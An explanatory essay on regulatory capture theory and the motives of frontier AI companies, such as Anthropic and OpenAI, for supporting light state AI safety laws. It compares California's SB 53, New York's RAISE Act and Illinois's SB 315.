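# Regulatory capture or a seat at the table: judging why frontier AI companies support light AI laws

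## What regulatory capture is and how it differs from taking part in rule-making

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence turns a law or a regulator away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Economists developed the idea by studying railways, trucking and oil, and it is now a standard accusation in American disputes over regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2024 the largest AI developers have endorsed some laws that bind them, opposed others and drafted one of their own. Critics call the endorsements capture, while supporters call them responsible participation and add that legislators could hardly write such laws without help from the people who build the systems. Both descriptions can fit the same press release, so anyone judging an endorsement needs to know what would make either one true.

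### The vocabulary of the bills

The companies discussed here are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. Laws usually identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The laws often use annual revenue as well. A developer's safety framework is a document it publishes on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. A third-party audit is a review of a developer's models or practices by an outside body.

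A light statute mainly requires developers to publish and report information, and at most to undergo periodic outside review. It lets them choose their own safety standards. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is an example. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the bill requires the largest developers to make their safety protocols public and exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million. A heavier law would set the safety standard itself, or forbid developers from releasing a model until a regulator had approved it.

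Preemption is a rule in a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Ceiling preemption bars states from going further than the federal law, while floor preemption overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. The choice between them can matter more than the duties in the bill. A weak federal law with a ceiling lowers protection in any state that already has a stricter law, whereas a floor would leave the stricter law in force. Congress can also bar states from acting without replacing their laws. Amodei objected for that reason to a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted down 99 to 1 in 2025.

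### Stigler and the public interest theory

According to the public interest theory, governments regulate to protect the public, chiefly by correcting market failures, in which an unregulated market leaves people worse off than they need to be, as when a factory's smoke harms its neighbours. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued instead, in *The theory of economic regulation*, that as a rule industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have associated Stigler with the idea ever since.

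Stigler's reasoning starts from the state's power to compel, which no company has. An industry with political power could ask for a subsidy, but the money would attract newcomers who would share it, whereas rules can keep newcomers out. American limits on oil imports cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, and Stigler argued that refiners had not demanded cash instead because they would have had to split it with every new refinery. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, and he cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator, which had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Voters would reject such schemes in a direct and informed vote. But a vote on every issue would cost far too much, so they give wide discretion to representatives, whom a small and well-organised group can influence.

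Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. Together these factors account for about half the variation between states in the limits on four-wheel trucks. This is good evidence that organised interests influence law, but it doesn't show that they are the only influence, since Stigler included road quality to represent the public's concern about damage to highways.

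Later economists have kept Stigler's insight but no longer claim that it holds "as a rule". An anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's model, accepts that a rule may do good on balance and still favour large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). In that account, proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs a small innovator relatively more than an established company, and the bank-safety rules of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business.

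Stigler's method of deducing a law's intended effects from its actual effects also had a flaw. The economist Roger Noll pointed out in 1989 that every regulation moves money from someone to someone else, so a search for winners will always find some. By Stigler's standard, an AI company that gains anything from a law would count as having captured it.

### Stricter definitions

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set out to replace that standard. Under the definition that Carpenter and Moss (2014) give in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Someone who alleges capture should therefore:

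- say what the public interest is in the matter at hand, in terms definite enough for an opponent to show that they are wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry acted with intent to bring about the move, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Few accusations of capture meet that standard. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board probably the closest American case, but even there the evidence of what the airlines did to bring the policy about falls short. They also reject a famous letter that generations of scholars have quoted as proof of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand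 for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would shield the railroads from cruder laws. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected the commission to be useful. Judging whether the commission went on to serve the railroads requires evidence about the commission itself.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a regulation, but the public remains better off than with no regulation at all. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. Suppose that a bill as first drafted would have brought the public a net benefit of 10 units, and that lobbying cuts the benefit to 4. The bill is still worth passing. If lobbying had cut the benefit to minus 2, the bill would not be worth passing. Someone judging the bill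 therefore needs to compare it with the law that would otherwise have passed, to find out whether capture occurred, and with no law, to find out whether the capture is weak or strong. In the conclusion to the volume, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most and perhaps all regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, proof of some capture in an AI bill is seldom a sufficient reason to vote against it.

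*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture in AI policy as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes both bad policy that companies had no part in and company involvement that leaves the public no worse off. Unlike Carpenter and Moss's definition, it does not require intent.

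### Where participation ends and capture begins

A committee that wants to require safety tests before developers release a model has to know which tests exist, how long they take and what a bad result looks like. Most people who know these things work for the developers. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable because it gives regulators technical expertise and insight into what happens inside the companies, both of which they consider especially important in AI.

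The same dependence makes capture possible. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, notes that the process need not be corrupt. Officials who spend their days with a company's engineers may come to see its problems as the engineers do. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the largest technology firms to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technologies to general law, such as fraud and liability law. That would reduce the opportunities for capture, but it would also give up whatever a specific law could do before harm occurs, which is the main purpose of most frontier AI bills.

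Anyone who does not want to go that far has to distinguish participation from capture by the result. Participation becomes capture when influence makes the outcome worse in a way that benefits the industry, whatever the motive.

Motive, influence and outcome need to be judged separately, as a hypothetical bill shows. The bill requires a yearly third-party audit of every frontier developer. One company's safety team sincerely believes that no competent auditors exist and tells the committee so, and the committee deletes the audit. The team is mistaken, because auditors were available and would have caught serious lapses. The company had a good motive and real influence, but the public got a worse law and the company saved the cost of an audit. Now suppose that a different company, proud of its own security, wants to embarrass a careless rival and persuades the committee to add a duty to protect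 models from theft. Its motive was selfish, but the new duty improves the law. Or suppose that a company with a bad motive lobbies hard against the audit, but the committee drops it only because the governor has threatened a veto over the cost to the state. The law is worse, but the company's lobbying did not cause the change.

Only the honest safety team's case counts as capture on the outcome test. Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, because the team did not knowingly push the law away from the public interest. Requiring intent suits scholars who want to explain how a regulation came about. The outcome test is more useful to a legislator's adviser, because the audit is missing from the bill whether or not the team was sincere, and the adviser can inspect drafts of the bill but not the team's intentions. Intent still matters in deciding how far to trust the company next time.

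### Opposite accusations under one name

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Another report by The Decoder connects the criticism to SB 53, which Anthropic was the only major AI company to back openly.

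This is Stigler's version of the charge, in which a company seeks heavy rules to shut out rivals. Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress was too slow. He wrote that the bill's revenue exemption protected startups and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. Startups were also among Anthropic's most important customers.

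If the exemption works as Amodei describes it, it is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 itself keeps small companies out, but a less complete answer to Sacks, who complained about state regulation in general. A rule can also favor small firms and still be a product of capture. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received an allowance equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, yet Stigler counted the quotas as a regulation that the industry had acquired. The point about customers shows that Anthropic has reason to want startups that buy its models to do well, but it is much weaker evidence about startups that train competing models. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that allege capture when the allegation serves their own interests. Sacks has a motive because he invests in startups, but that proves as little about his argument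 as Anthropic's motives prove about SB 53.

The two men returned to the dispute in August 2026, after Sacks had left the post. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Sacks repeated the charge and warned that an AI agency would work like the state offices that license drivers, with models queuing for approval. Amodei answered that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He is right, but this also applies to his own proposal. Quartz (2026) reported that in July he had called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, with an exemption for less capable models from startups and universities. Such testing could plausibly create a queue, unlike a duty to publish a document, and the exemption protects a small developer only while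 its models remain less capable. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, although large chains probably find it easier to comply. A rule may therefore favour big companies somewhat and still be worth having.

Other critics make the opposite accusation, that companies use their influence to get weak rules or none. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and observe that most talk of capture in recent decades has been about it. One of the tools was preemption, as when two federal banking regulators ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. Most of the AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak or absent regulation, and few worried about barriers to competitors.

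Corrosive capture is the more natural charge against support for a light statute. Requiring companies to publish their own safety frameworks keeps few rivals out, but it could satisfy the demand for supervision in the way Olney had in mind. To support the charge, a critic has to identify a stricter law that would otherwise have passed. If none had a chance of passing, the statute may be weak, but not because of company influence. The two kinds of capture also have different remedies. Sacks wants less regulation, which would remove an entry barrier but complete a corrosive capture. The remedy for corrosive capture is a stronger law. One statute could deserve both accusations only if it cost large companies little and small ones a great deal, a pattern economists call raising rivals' costs.

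Companies are also accused of steering lawmakers' attention towards some risks and away from others, so that a law can be sound in everything it covers and still reflect the industry's priorities. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as overlooked AI risks, treats capture as a problem of deciding which harms policy should take up, and in what order. It argues that a few corporations hold so much power over generative AI that they shape the public's understanding of AI safety. It also acknowledges that think tanks, campaign groups and academics compete to set the agenda, which makes the companies' own influence hard to isolate.

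This accusation is the hardest to prove. Carpenter and Moss would count a shift in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and firms had deliberately caused it for private gain. Under the outcome test, critics need not prove intent, but they must still show harm. A company whose staff sincerely fear a catastrophe, and say so at every hearing, may well draw a legislature's attention towards catastrophic risks and away from surveillance or lost skills. Whether this leaves the public worse off depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which the company and its critics already disagree about.

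## Why a company would support a law that binds it

Knowing why a company supports a bill helps predict what it will do when the bill changes or a stricter one appears. The endorsement alone is poor evidence of the motive, because different motives can lead to the same endorsement. Economists faced this problem when companies began to make pollution cuts that no law required. Innes and Sam (2008) list possible motives: discouraging environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards, encouraging tighter standards that would hurt competitors, avoiding lawsuits and boycotts, and getting fewer inspections. Cutting pollution is consistent with all of these, so an observer has to look at what else the company does to tell them apart.

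### Writing existing practice into law

The simplest explanation is that the bill requires what the company already does. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The company already published a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and "system cards" describing what its models could do. A California State Senate press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, similarly described SB 53 as codifying voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

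A company with this motive will support duties that match what it already does and resist duties that go further. Such a law may still be useful, since a company can drop a voluntary practice whenever it likes. But the company's support is weak evidence of its commitment to safety, because the law will change little about its conduct.

This explanation is also incomplete. If a company already does what a bill requires, that explains why it doesn't object, but not why it would put effort and political goodwill into supporting a bill that changes nothing for it. The reason usually given is the bill's effect on other companies.

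### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that raises its rivals' costs more than its own. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. The large firm loses the most from predatory pricing because it sells the most, and any reward comes later. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, because competitors with higher costs produce less, and the large firm can then raise its price or take a larger share of the market even if no competitor leaves. A mandatory product standard can shut competitors out at almost no cost to a firm that already meets it.

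In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm sets the price and small firms follow it. A rule is certain to raise the dominant firm's profit if it raises the price at which the firm can sell its existing output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. Suppose a rule adds $10 to the small firms' cost of producing one more unit and $2 to the dominant firm's average cost, and the market price rises by $6 as a result. The dominant firm then earns $4 more on every unit, although the rule binds it too. The gain is smaller if customers can easily do without the product, because the price then rises less.

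A light statute tends to impose fixed costs. Writing a safety framework, for example, costs about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost gives a surviving competitor no reason to produce less, so it protects the large firm mainly by driving smaller firms out or discouraging new ones from entering.

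Such a cost would weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Suppose that compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion, but 3.3 percent, a share about 67 times as large, for one that takes in $600 million. OpenAI (2025) accepted the general point in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

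With a revenue cutoff of $500 million, like the one in California's law, a startup with revenue of $100 million would pay nothing instead of 20 percent of its revenue. The cutoff therefore exempts the companies for which the argument was strongest. The heaviest burden, 4 percent of revenue, now falls on a developer just above the cutoff, so a critic has to argue that the large company wants to hold back mid-sized competitors. That is possible, since a fast-growing developer with $600 million in revenue may worry an incumbent more than any startup does. The cutoff also makes it costly to grow past $500 million. A company whose revenue rises from $495 million to $505 million takes in $10 million more but has to pay $20 million.

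A revenue cutoff protects small competitors, but it does less for those whose methods differ from the incumbent's. For example, a duty to withdraw a dangerous model is much easier to meet for a company that runs the model on its own servers than for one that has published it for anyone to download. The cutoff would not exempt a large open-source developer from that duty. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks's complaint against Anthropic covered open-source models as well as startups.

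A company that supports a law to raise its rivals' costs will favour rules with high fixed costs or standards built around its own methods, and it will resist exemptions. Anthropic's early proposal to exempt companies with low revenue from SB 53 therefore counts against this motive for startups, but it has little bearing on larger rivals.

### Forestalling a stricter law

A company may also support a modest law to make a stricter one less likely, which is called forestalling. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) models a version in which companies restrain themselves without any law.

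In the model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for a legal limit. If they do, the companies lobby back and the political process sets the limit. Because lobbying takes time and money, consumers will settle for a smaller cut than a law would have brought, and companies can profit by offering just enough to keep them from organising. The more credible the threat of regulation, the more the companies have to offer. If organising is so difficult that consumers would never attempt it, the companies offer nothing. If it is very easy, the necessary offer may cost so much that the companies prefer to fight.

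Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation leads companies to restrain themselves, using American data on 17 toxic chemicals. Releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation limited them. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of industrial output. This fits the model, but the federal government had only just begun to collect the figures, so there were no earlier ones for comparison.

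Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the political half of the argument in experiments. They found that even modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. A statute binds every company it covers, so it might reduce demand for strict regulation more than a voluntary pledge would.

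A light law might also make stricter ones more likely, by giving other legislators a text to build on. California's and New York's light laws did not prevent Illinois from passing a stricter one in 2026. The Illinois law largely follows theirs but adds the first American requirement for annual third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

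Another illustrative calculation shows the company's interest separately from the public's. Suppose a strict law would cost a company 100 and has a 40 percent chance of passing, for an expected cost of 40. A modest law would cost the company 10 and, if passed, would reduce the chance of the strict law to 10 percent. The strict law would replace the modest one, so the company's expected cost would then be 90 percent of 10 plus 10 percent of 100, or 19. Because 19 is less than 40, the company has good reason to support the modest law.

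Suppose that the strict law is worth 60 to the public. Without the modest law, the public can expect 40 percent of 60, or 24. What it can expect with the modest law depends on how good that law is:

- If the modest law is worth 10, the public can expect 90 percent of 10 plus 10 percent of 60, or 15. It loses 9 by the exchange.
- If the modest law is worth 30, the public can expect 27 plus 6, or 33. It gains 9.

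The public breaks even when the modest law is worth 20. The company's total is 40 without the modest law and 19 with it, whatever that law is worth to the public. So proof that a company wanted to forestall a stricter law doesn't show whether the public lost anything.

By contrast, Maxwell and colleagues find that consumers always gain when companies forestall regulation, provided that each side's lobbying has little influence on how well the other side's works. Consumers in their model can always lobby, and they refrain only if the companies' offer leaves them at least as well off. In the numerical example, the public has no such choice, and the modest law might reduce the chance of the strict one simply because legislators consider the problem solved and move on. To decide which case a real bill resembles, an adviser can ask whether the people who wanted the stricter law agreed to settle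 or whether legislators stopped listening to them.

A company has reason to forestall a strict law only if that law has a real chance of passing. If the strict law had started with only a 15 percent chance, the modest law would have raised the company's expected cost from 15 to 19, and the company would have opposed it. Support that appears alongside a serious stricter bill and fades when that bill fails is therefore a sign of forestalling. SB 53 is a doubtful case. KQED noted that Anthropic endorsed it a year after Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, the 2024 bill SB 1047. The veto suggests that a stricter California law was unlikely to be enacted, although a later governor might have signed one.

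### One national rule, legal protection and public trust

National companies dislike following different rules in each state. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI warned that some 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures could create a patchwork of rules, and asked California to create a model that other states could follow. It also asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or had signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's AI code of practice. OpenAI said it had committed to work with the center and had signed the code, so under this proposal it would probably have complied with California's law from the first day.

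A company that wants uniform rules has a reason to support a light state law if other states are likely to copy it. California, New York and Illinois now share a template that has "effectively become a national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm adds that developers must still plan for differences in audits, whistleblower rules and the agencies in charge.

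A company may ask for a single federal law because it wants uniform rules, weak rules, or both. If it mainly wants uniformity, it should be willing to accept a fairly strict law. A company that asks Congress to override state laws but resists every serious duty in the federal bill wants something besides uniformity. A patchwork of state laws hurts small competitors most, because each extra set of rules adds a fixed cost, so a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have less reason to complain about it.

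Some bills also include a liability shield, which protects a company from being sued or penalised for harm if it meets stated conditions. The shield can make an otherwise unwelcome law attractive when the lawsuits it prevents would cost the company more than complying with the law. OpenAI supported one Illinois bill that would limit liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. If the company supports the bill for this protection, its support should disappear when legislators remove the shield.

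Not every liability provision shields companies, however. In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic welcomed the bill for clarifying the standard of care, meaning how careful the law expects a company to be (summarised in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). The bill tied a company's liability to its own safety plan, which reassures companies with good plans but leaves those with bad ones open to lawsuits. How much such a rule shields a company depends on whether following the plan ends a lawsuit or is only something for the court to consider.

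A company may support a law that binds it in order to gain public trust. AI is unpopular in the United States, and public hostility has contributed to opposition to new data centres. Fortune reports that another of Amodei's critics in the August 2026 dispute blamed him for AI's unpopularity. A company facing this hostility might welcome a law that lets it tell customers and voters that the government oversees it.

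How strong a law a company wants will depend on whose trust it needs. Voters may be satisfied that a safety law exists, but a bank or hospital about to rely on a model will want to know whether anybody checks the developer's statements. A company that hopes to win such customers may genuinely prefer a law with outside audits. A company that wants a good general reputation will publicise its endorsement widely and take little interest in the details of enforcement.

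### A level field for safety spending

Anthropic gave a different argument for SB 53. It wrote that without a legal requirement, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" as they competed. A law would let each developer stay open about risks without falling behind its competitors.

An illustrative game with two labs shows how this works. Each lab has to decide whether to run an expensive safety test before it releases a model. The test costs the lab 4. Each test that either lab runs is worth 2.5 to both of them, because an accident at one would bring down public anger and harsh regulation on the other. If only one lab tests, the delay also costs it 3 in sales, which go to its rival. The payoffs are as follows, with Lab A's first:

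| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | 1, 1 | -4.5, 5.5 |
| **Lab A skips** | 5.5, -4.5 | 0, 0 |

If Lab B skips the test, Lab A gets 0 by skipping and -4.5 by testing. If Lab B tests, Lab A gets 5.5 by skipping and 1 by testing. Whatever Lab B does, Lab A does better by skipping, and the same is true for Lab B. So both skip and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had tested. Both labs therefore have reason to support a law that makes them both test.

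Neither lab in this example cares about the public. Suppose instead that Lab A's leaders do, and that they place an extra value of 3 on every test because of the people it protects. If Lab B skips, testing alone is worth -1.5 to Lab A, which is still worse than 0. If both test, the outcome is worth 7. Lab A would therefore campaign hard for a law requiring the test but keep skipping it until the law passed. A legislator would be wrong to call such a company hypocritical. A sincere company may support a rule that it does not follow alone, because doing so would lose it business to a competitor and achieve only part of the benefit.

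An insincere company with a good excuse would probably act the same way. One place to look for a difference is enforcement. In the example, a law changes behaviour only if the expected penalty for skipping exceeds 4.5, so if the state would catch one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 45. A lab that wants a level playing field should therefore ask for real penalties and a reasonable chance of detection, and it should want the law to cover every serious competitor. OpenAI observed in its letter that Chinese AI companies are unlikely to follow American state laws. To the extent that those companies compete for the same customers, a state law leaves part of the problem unsolved.

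A light law puts competitors on equal terms only in what it requires of them. SB 53 holds developers to the commitments in their safety frameworks, but a developer can leave an expensive test out of its framework. Anthropic made a correspondingly narrow claim, that the bill creates a level playing field for disclosure. Whether developers run such tests depends on how customers, investors and the press react to a framework with an obvious gap.

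The level-field argument is easy to confuse with raising rivals' costs, because in both cases the company wants its competitors to spend more. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic said it was investing heavily in safety and wanted to encourage the same attitude across the industry, which would suit either purpose. But if someone invented a test that was just as good at half the price, a lab that wanted a level field would be glad for its rivals to use it, while a lab that wanted to burden them would insist on the expensive one.

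Companies that want to forestall regulation are also tempted to let others do the work of placating the public. Maxwell and colleagues show that when companies can't coordinate, they voluntarily restrain themselves less than would suit the industry as a whole. A modest law solves this problem by making every company contribute. A company can therefore argue honestly for a level playing field even when its aim is to spare the industry stricter rules.

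### Sincere concern about risk

The people who run a company may believe that the technology is dangerous and that the law would make it safer. If so, they should support some duties that cost the company money, and keep asking for more after a modest law has passed. Anthropic made such requests when it endorsed SB 53. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules, and it warned that the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models.

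These requests are fairly weak evidence of sincerity. A company risks little by making a request until it appears in a bill that might pass, and Anthropic already published a good deal about its tests. A costly signal, an act that a company would find too expensive if it lacked the commitment, is stronger evidence. In the game with two labs, a lab will test alone only if its leaders put an extra value of more than 4.5 on the test. A lab that tests alone and loses sales as a result therefore shows that its leaders value the test that much, which a press release could not show.

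A company with sincere concerns may still not support the strictest bill. In its endorsement, Anthropic criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the earlier California effort, and in its 2024 letter it noted that best practices in AI safety were still developing. A worried engineer could reasonably fear that a law would lock in the wrong test for years. But a company could give the same reason for rejecting every demanding rule. The reason is more believable if the company says in advance which rule it would accept and then supports that rule when a legislator introduces it.

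### Bootleggers and Baptists

These reasons can operate together, and the best-known account of how they combine is by Bruce Yandle, a government economist. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed federal regulations. He expected industry to welcome his efforts to remove expensive rules, but some companies were afraid he would succeed. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) by analogy with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their competitors for a day.

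Sixteen years later, Yandle stated the theory more sharply in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, arguing that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it. The Baptists supply a moral case that politicians can repeat in public, and the bootleggers supply money and influence. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. The two groups disagree over details. Baptists might have liked a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers wanted a ban only on legal sales.

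Yandle's main example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive devices for cleaning smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because a plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for low-sulphur coal from the West. A limit on emissions would have let each plant choose the cheapest way to meet it. Yandle therefore advises looking for rules that prescribe a particular technology and rules that treat newcomers more strictly than existing firms.

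He also describes a company that profited from a rule that bound it. When protection of the northern spotted owl restricted logging in the Pacific Northwest, the timber company Weyerhaeuser limited cutting on 320,000 acres of its own land. The restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal forest on which other loggers depended. Lumber prices rose sharply, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly earnings rose by 81 percent. The restrictions raised rivals' costs, with environmentalists as Weyerhaeuser's allies, but they also gave the owls more habitat.

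The investor Marc Andreessen applied the analogy to AI in a 2023 interview (Fortune 2023). He compared calls for regulation to the campaign for Prohibition, which had both true believers and criminals who stood to get rich. His firm invests in technology startups, so he has an interest of his own. The comparison is useful but very easy to make, and finding someone who would profit from a law proves as little here as it did in Stigler's method.

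An AI company may employ both bootleggers and Baptists. A safety researcher may want a bill because she fears a catastrophe, while a colleague in the finance department likes what it would do to a competitor. It is more productive to go through the bill clause by clause, asking which provisions a person concerned only with safety would still want, than to ask which employee represents the company's real motive. Such a person would probably still want a duty to report serious incidents, but would not want a requirement to use one company's testing method where others work as well.

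### What each explanation predicts

Since a company can have several of these reasons at once, evidence against one does not establish another. Each nevertheless leads to different behaviour:

| Explanation | What the company is likely to do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | Support duties it already meets and resist those that go further | It supports a duty that would force it to make expensive changes |
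| Raising rivals' costs | Favour high fixed costs or its own methods as the standard; oppose exemptions | It proposes exempting the competitors it has most reason to fear |
| Forestalling | Back a modest law while a stricter one has a real chance | It also backs the stricter law, or backs the modest one when nothing stricter is in prospect |
| One national rule | Back bills that copy one another; accept a fairly strict national law | It seeks to override state laws while resisting serious federal duties |
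| Liability shield | Make its support depend on the shield | It keeps supporting the bill after legislators remove the shield |
| Public trust | Publicise its support and show little interest in enforcement, unless its customers demand proof | It works for strong provisions that bring it no publicity or customers |
| Level field | Seek effective penalties and coverage of all serious competitors; welcome cheaper ways to reach the same safety | It accepts weak enforcement, or opposes a cheaper test that works equally well |
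| Sincere concern | Support some duties that cost it money, and press for more after a modest law passes | It drops its demands whenever meeting them would be expensive |

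## Measuring how much a law would change

An adviser can judge how far a law merely codifies a company's existing practice by comparing the two and listing everything the company would have to start, stop or change.

The measured change depends on the date used as the baseline. A company that sees a law coming may adopt its requirements early, which would make the law seem to change nothing, so it is better to compare the law with what the company did before legislators introduced the bill. Duties under other laws also count as existing practice. If Illinois had copied California's law word for word, the copy would have added almost nothing for a developer that operates in both states, even if California's law had changed the developer's practices a lot.

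### Three laws from one template

Three states have passed laws on frontier developers. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

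*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three laws as oversight measures built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table below gives the main terms of SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

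| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| **Models covered** | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| **Large developers** | Annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| **Safety framework** | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same | Same |
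| **Changes to the framework** | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same |
| **Critical safety incidents** | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| **Imminent risk of death or serious injury** | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| **Third-party audit** | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| **Registration with the state** | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
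| **Maximum civil penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

### Who the law covers, and for which harms

All three laws apply to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. Compute used for later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most duties apply only to large developers. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a laboratory with no revenue is still "large" if a high-revenue company controls it.

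A smaller developer that crosses the compute threshold has to publish a short report with each new model, including facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the main civil penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that ignores these duties breaks the law without facing a fine under those clauses.

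The definition of harm also limits what the laws can change. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Company policies on discrimination or children's use of chatbots fall outside these laws.

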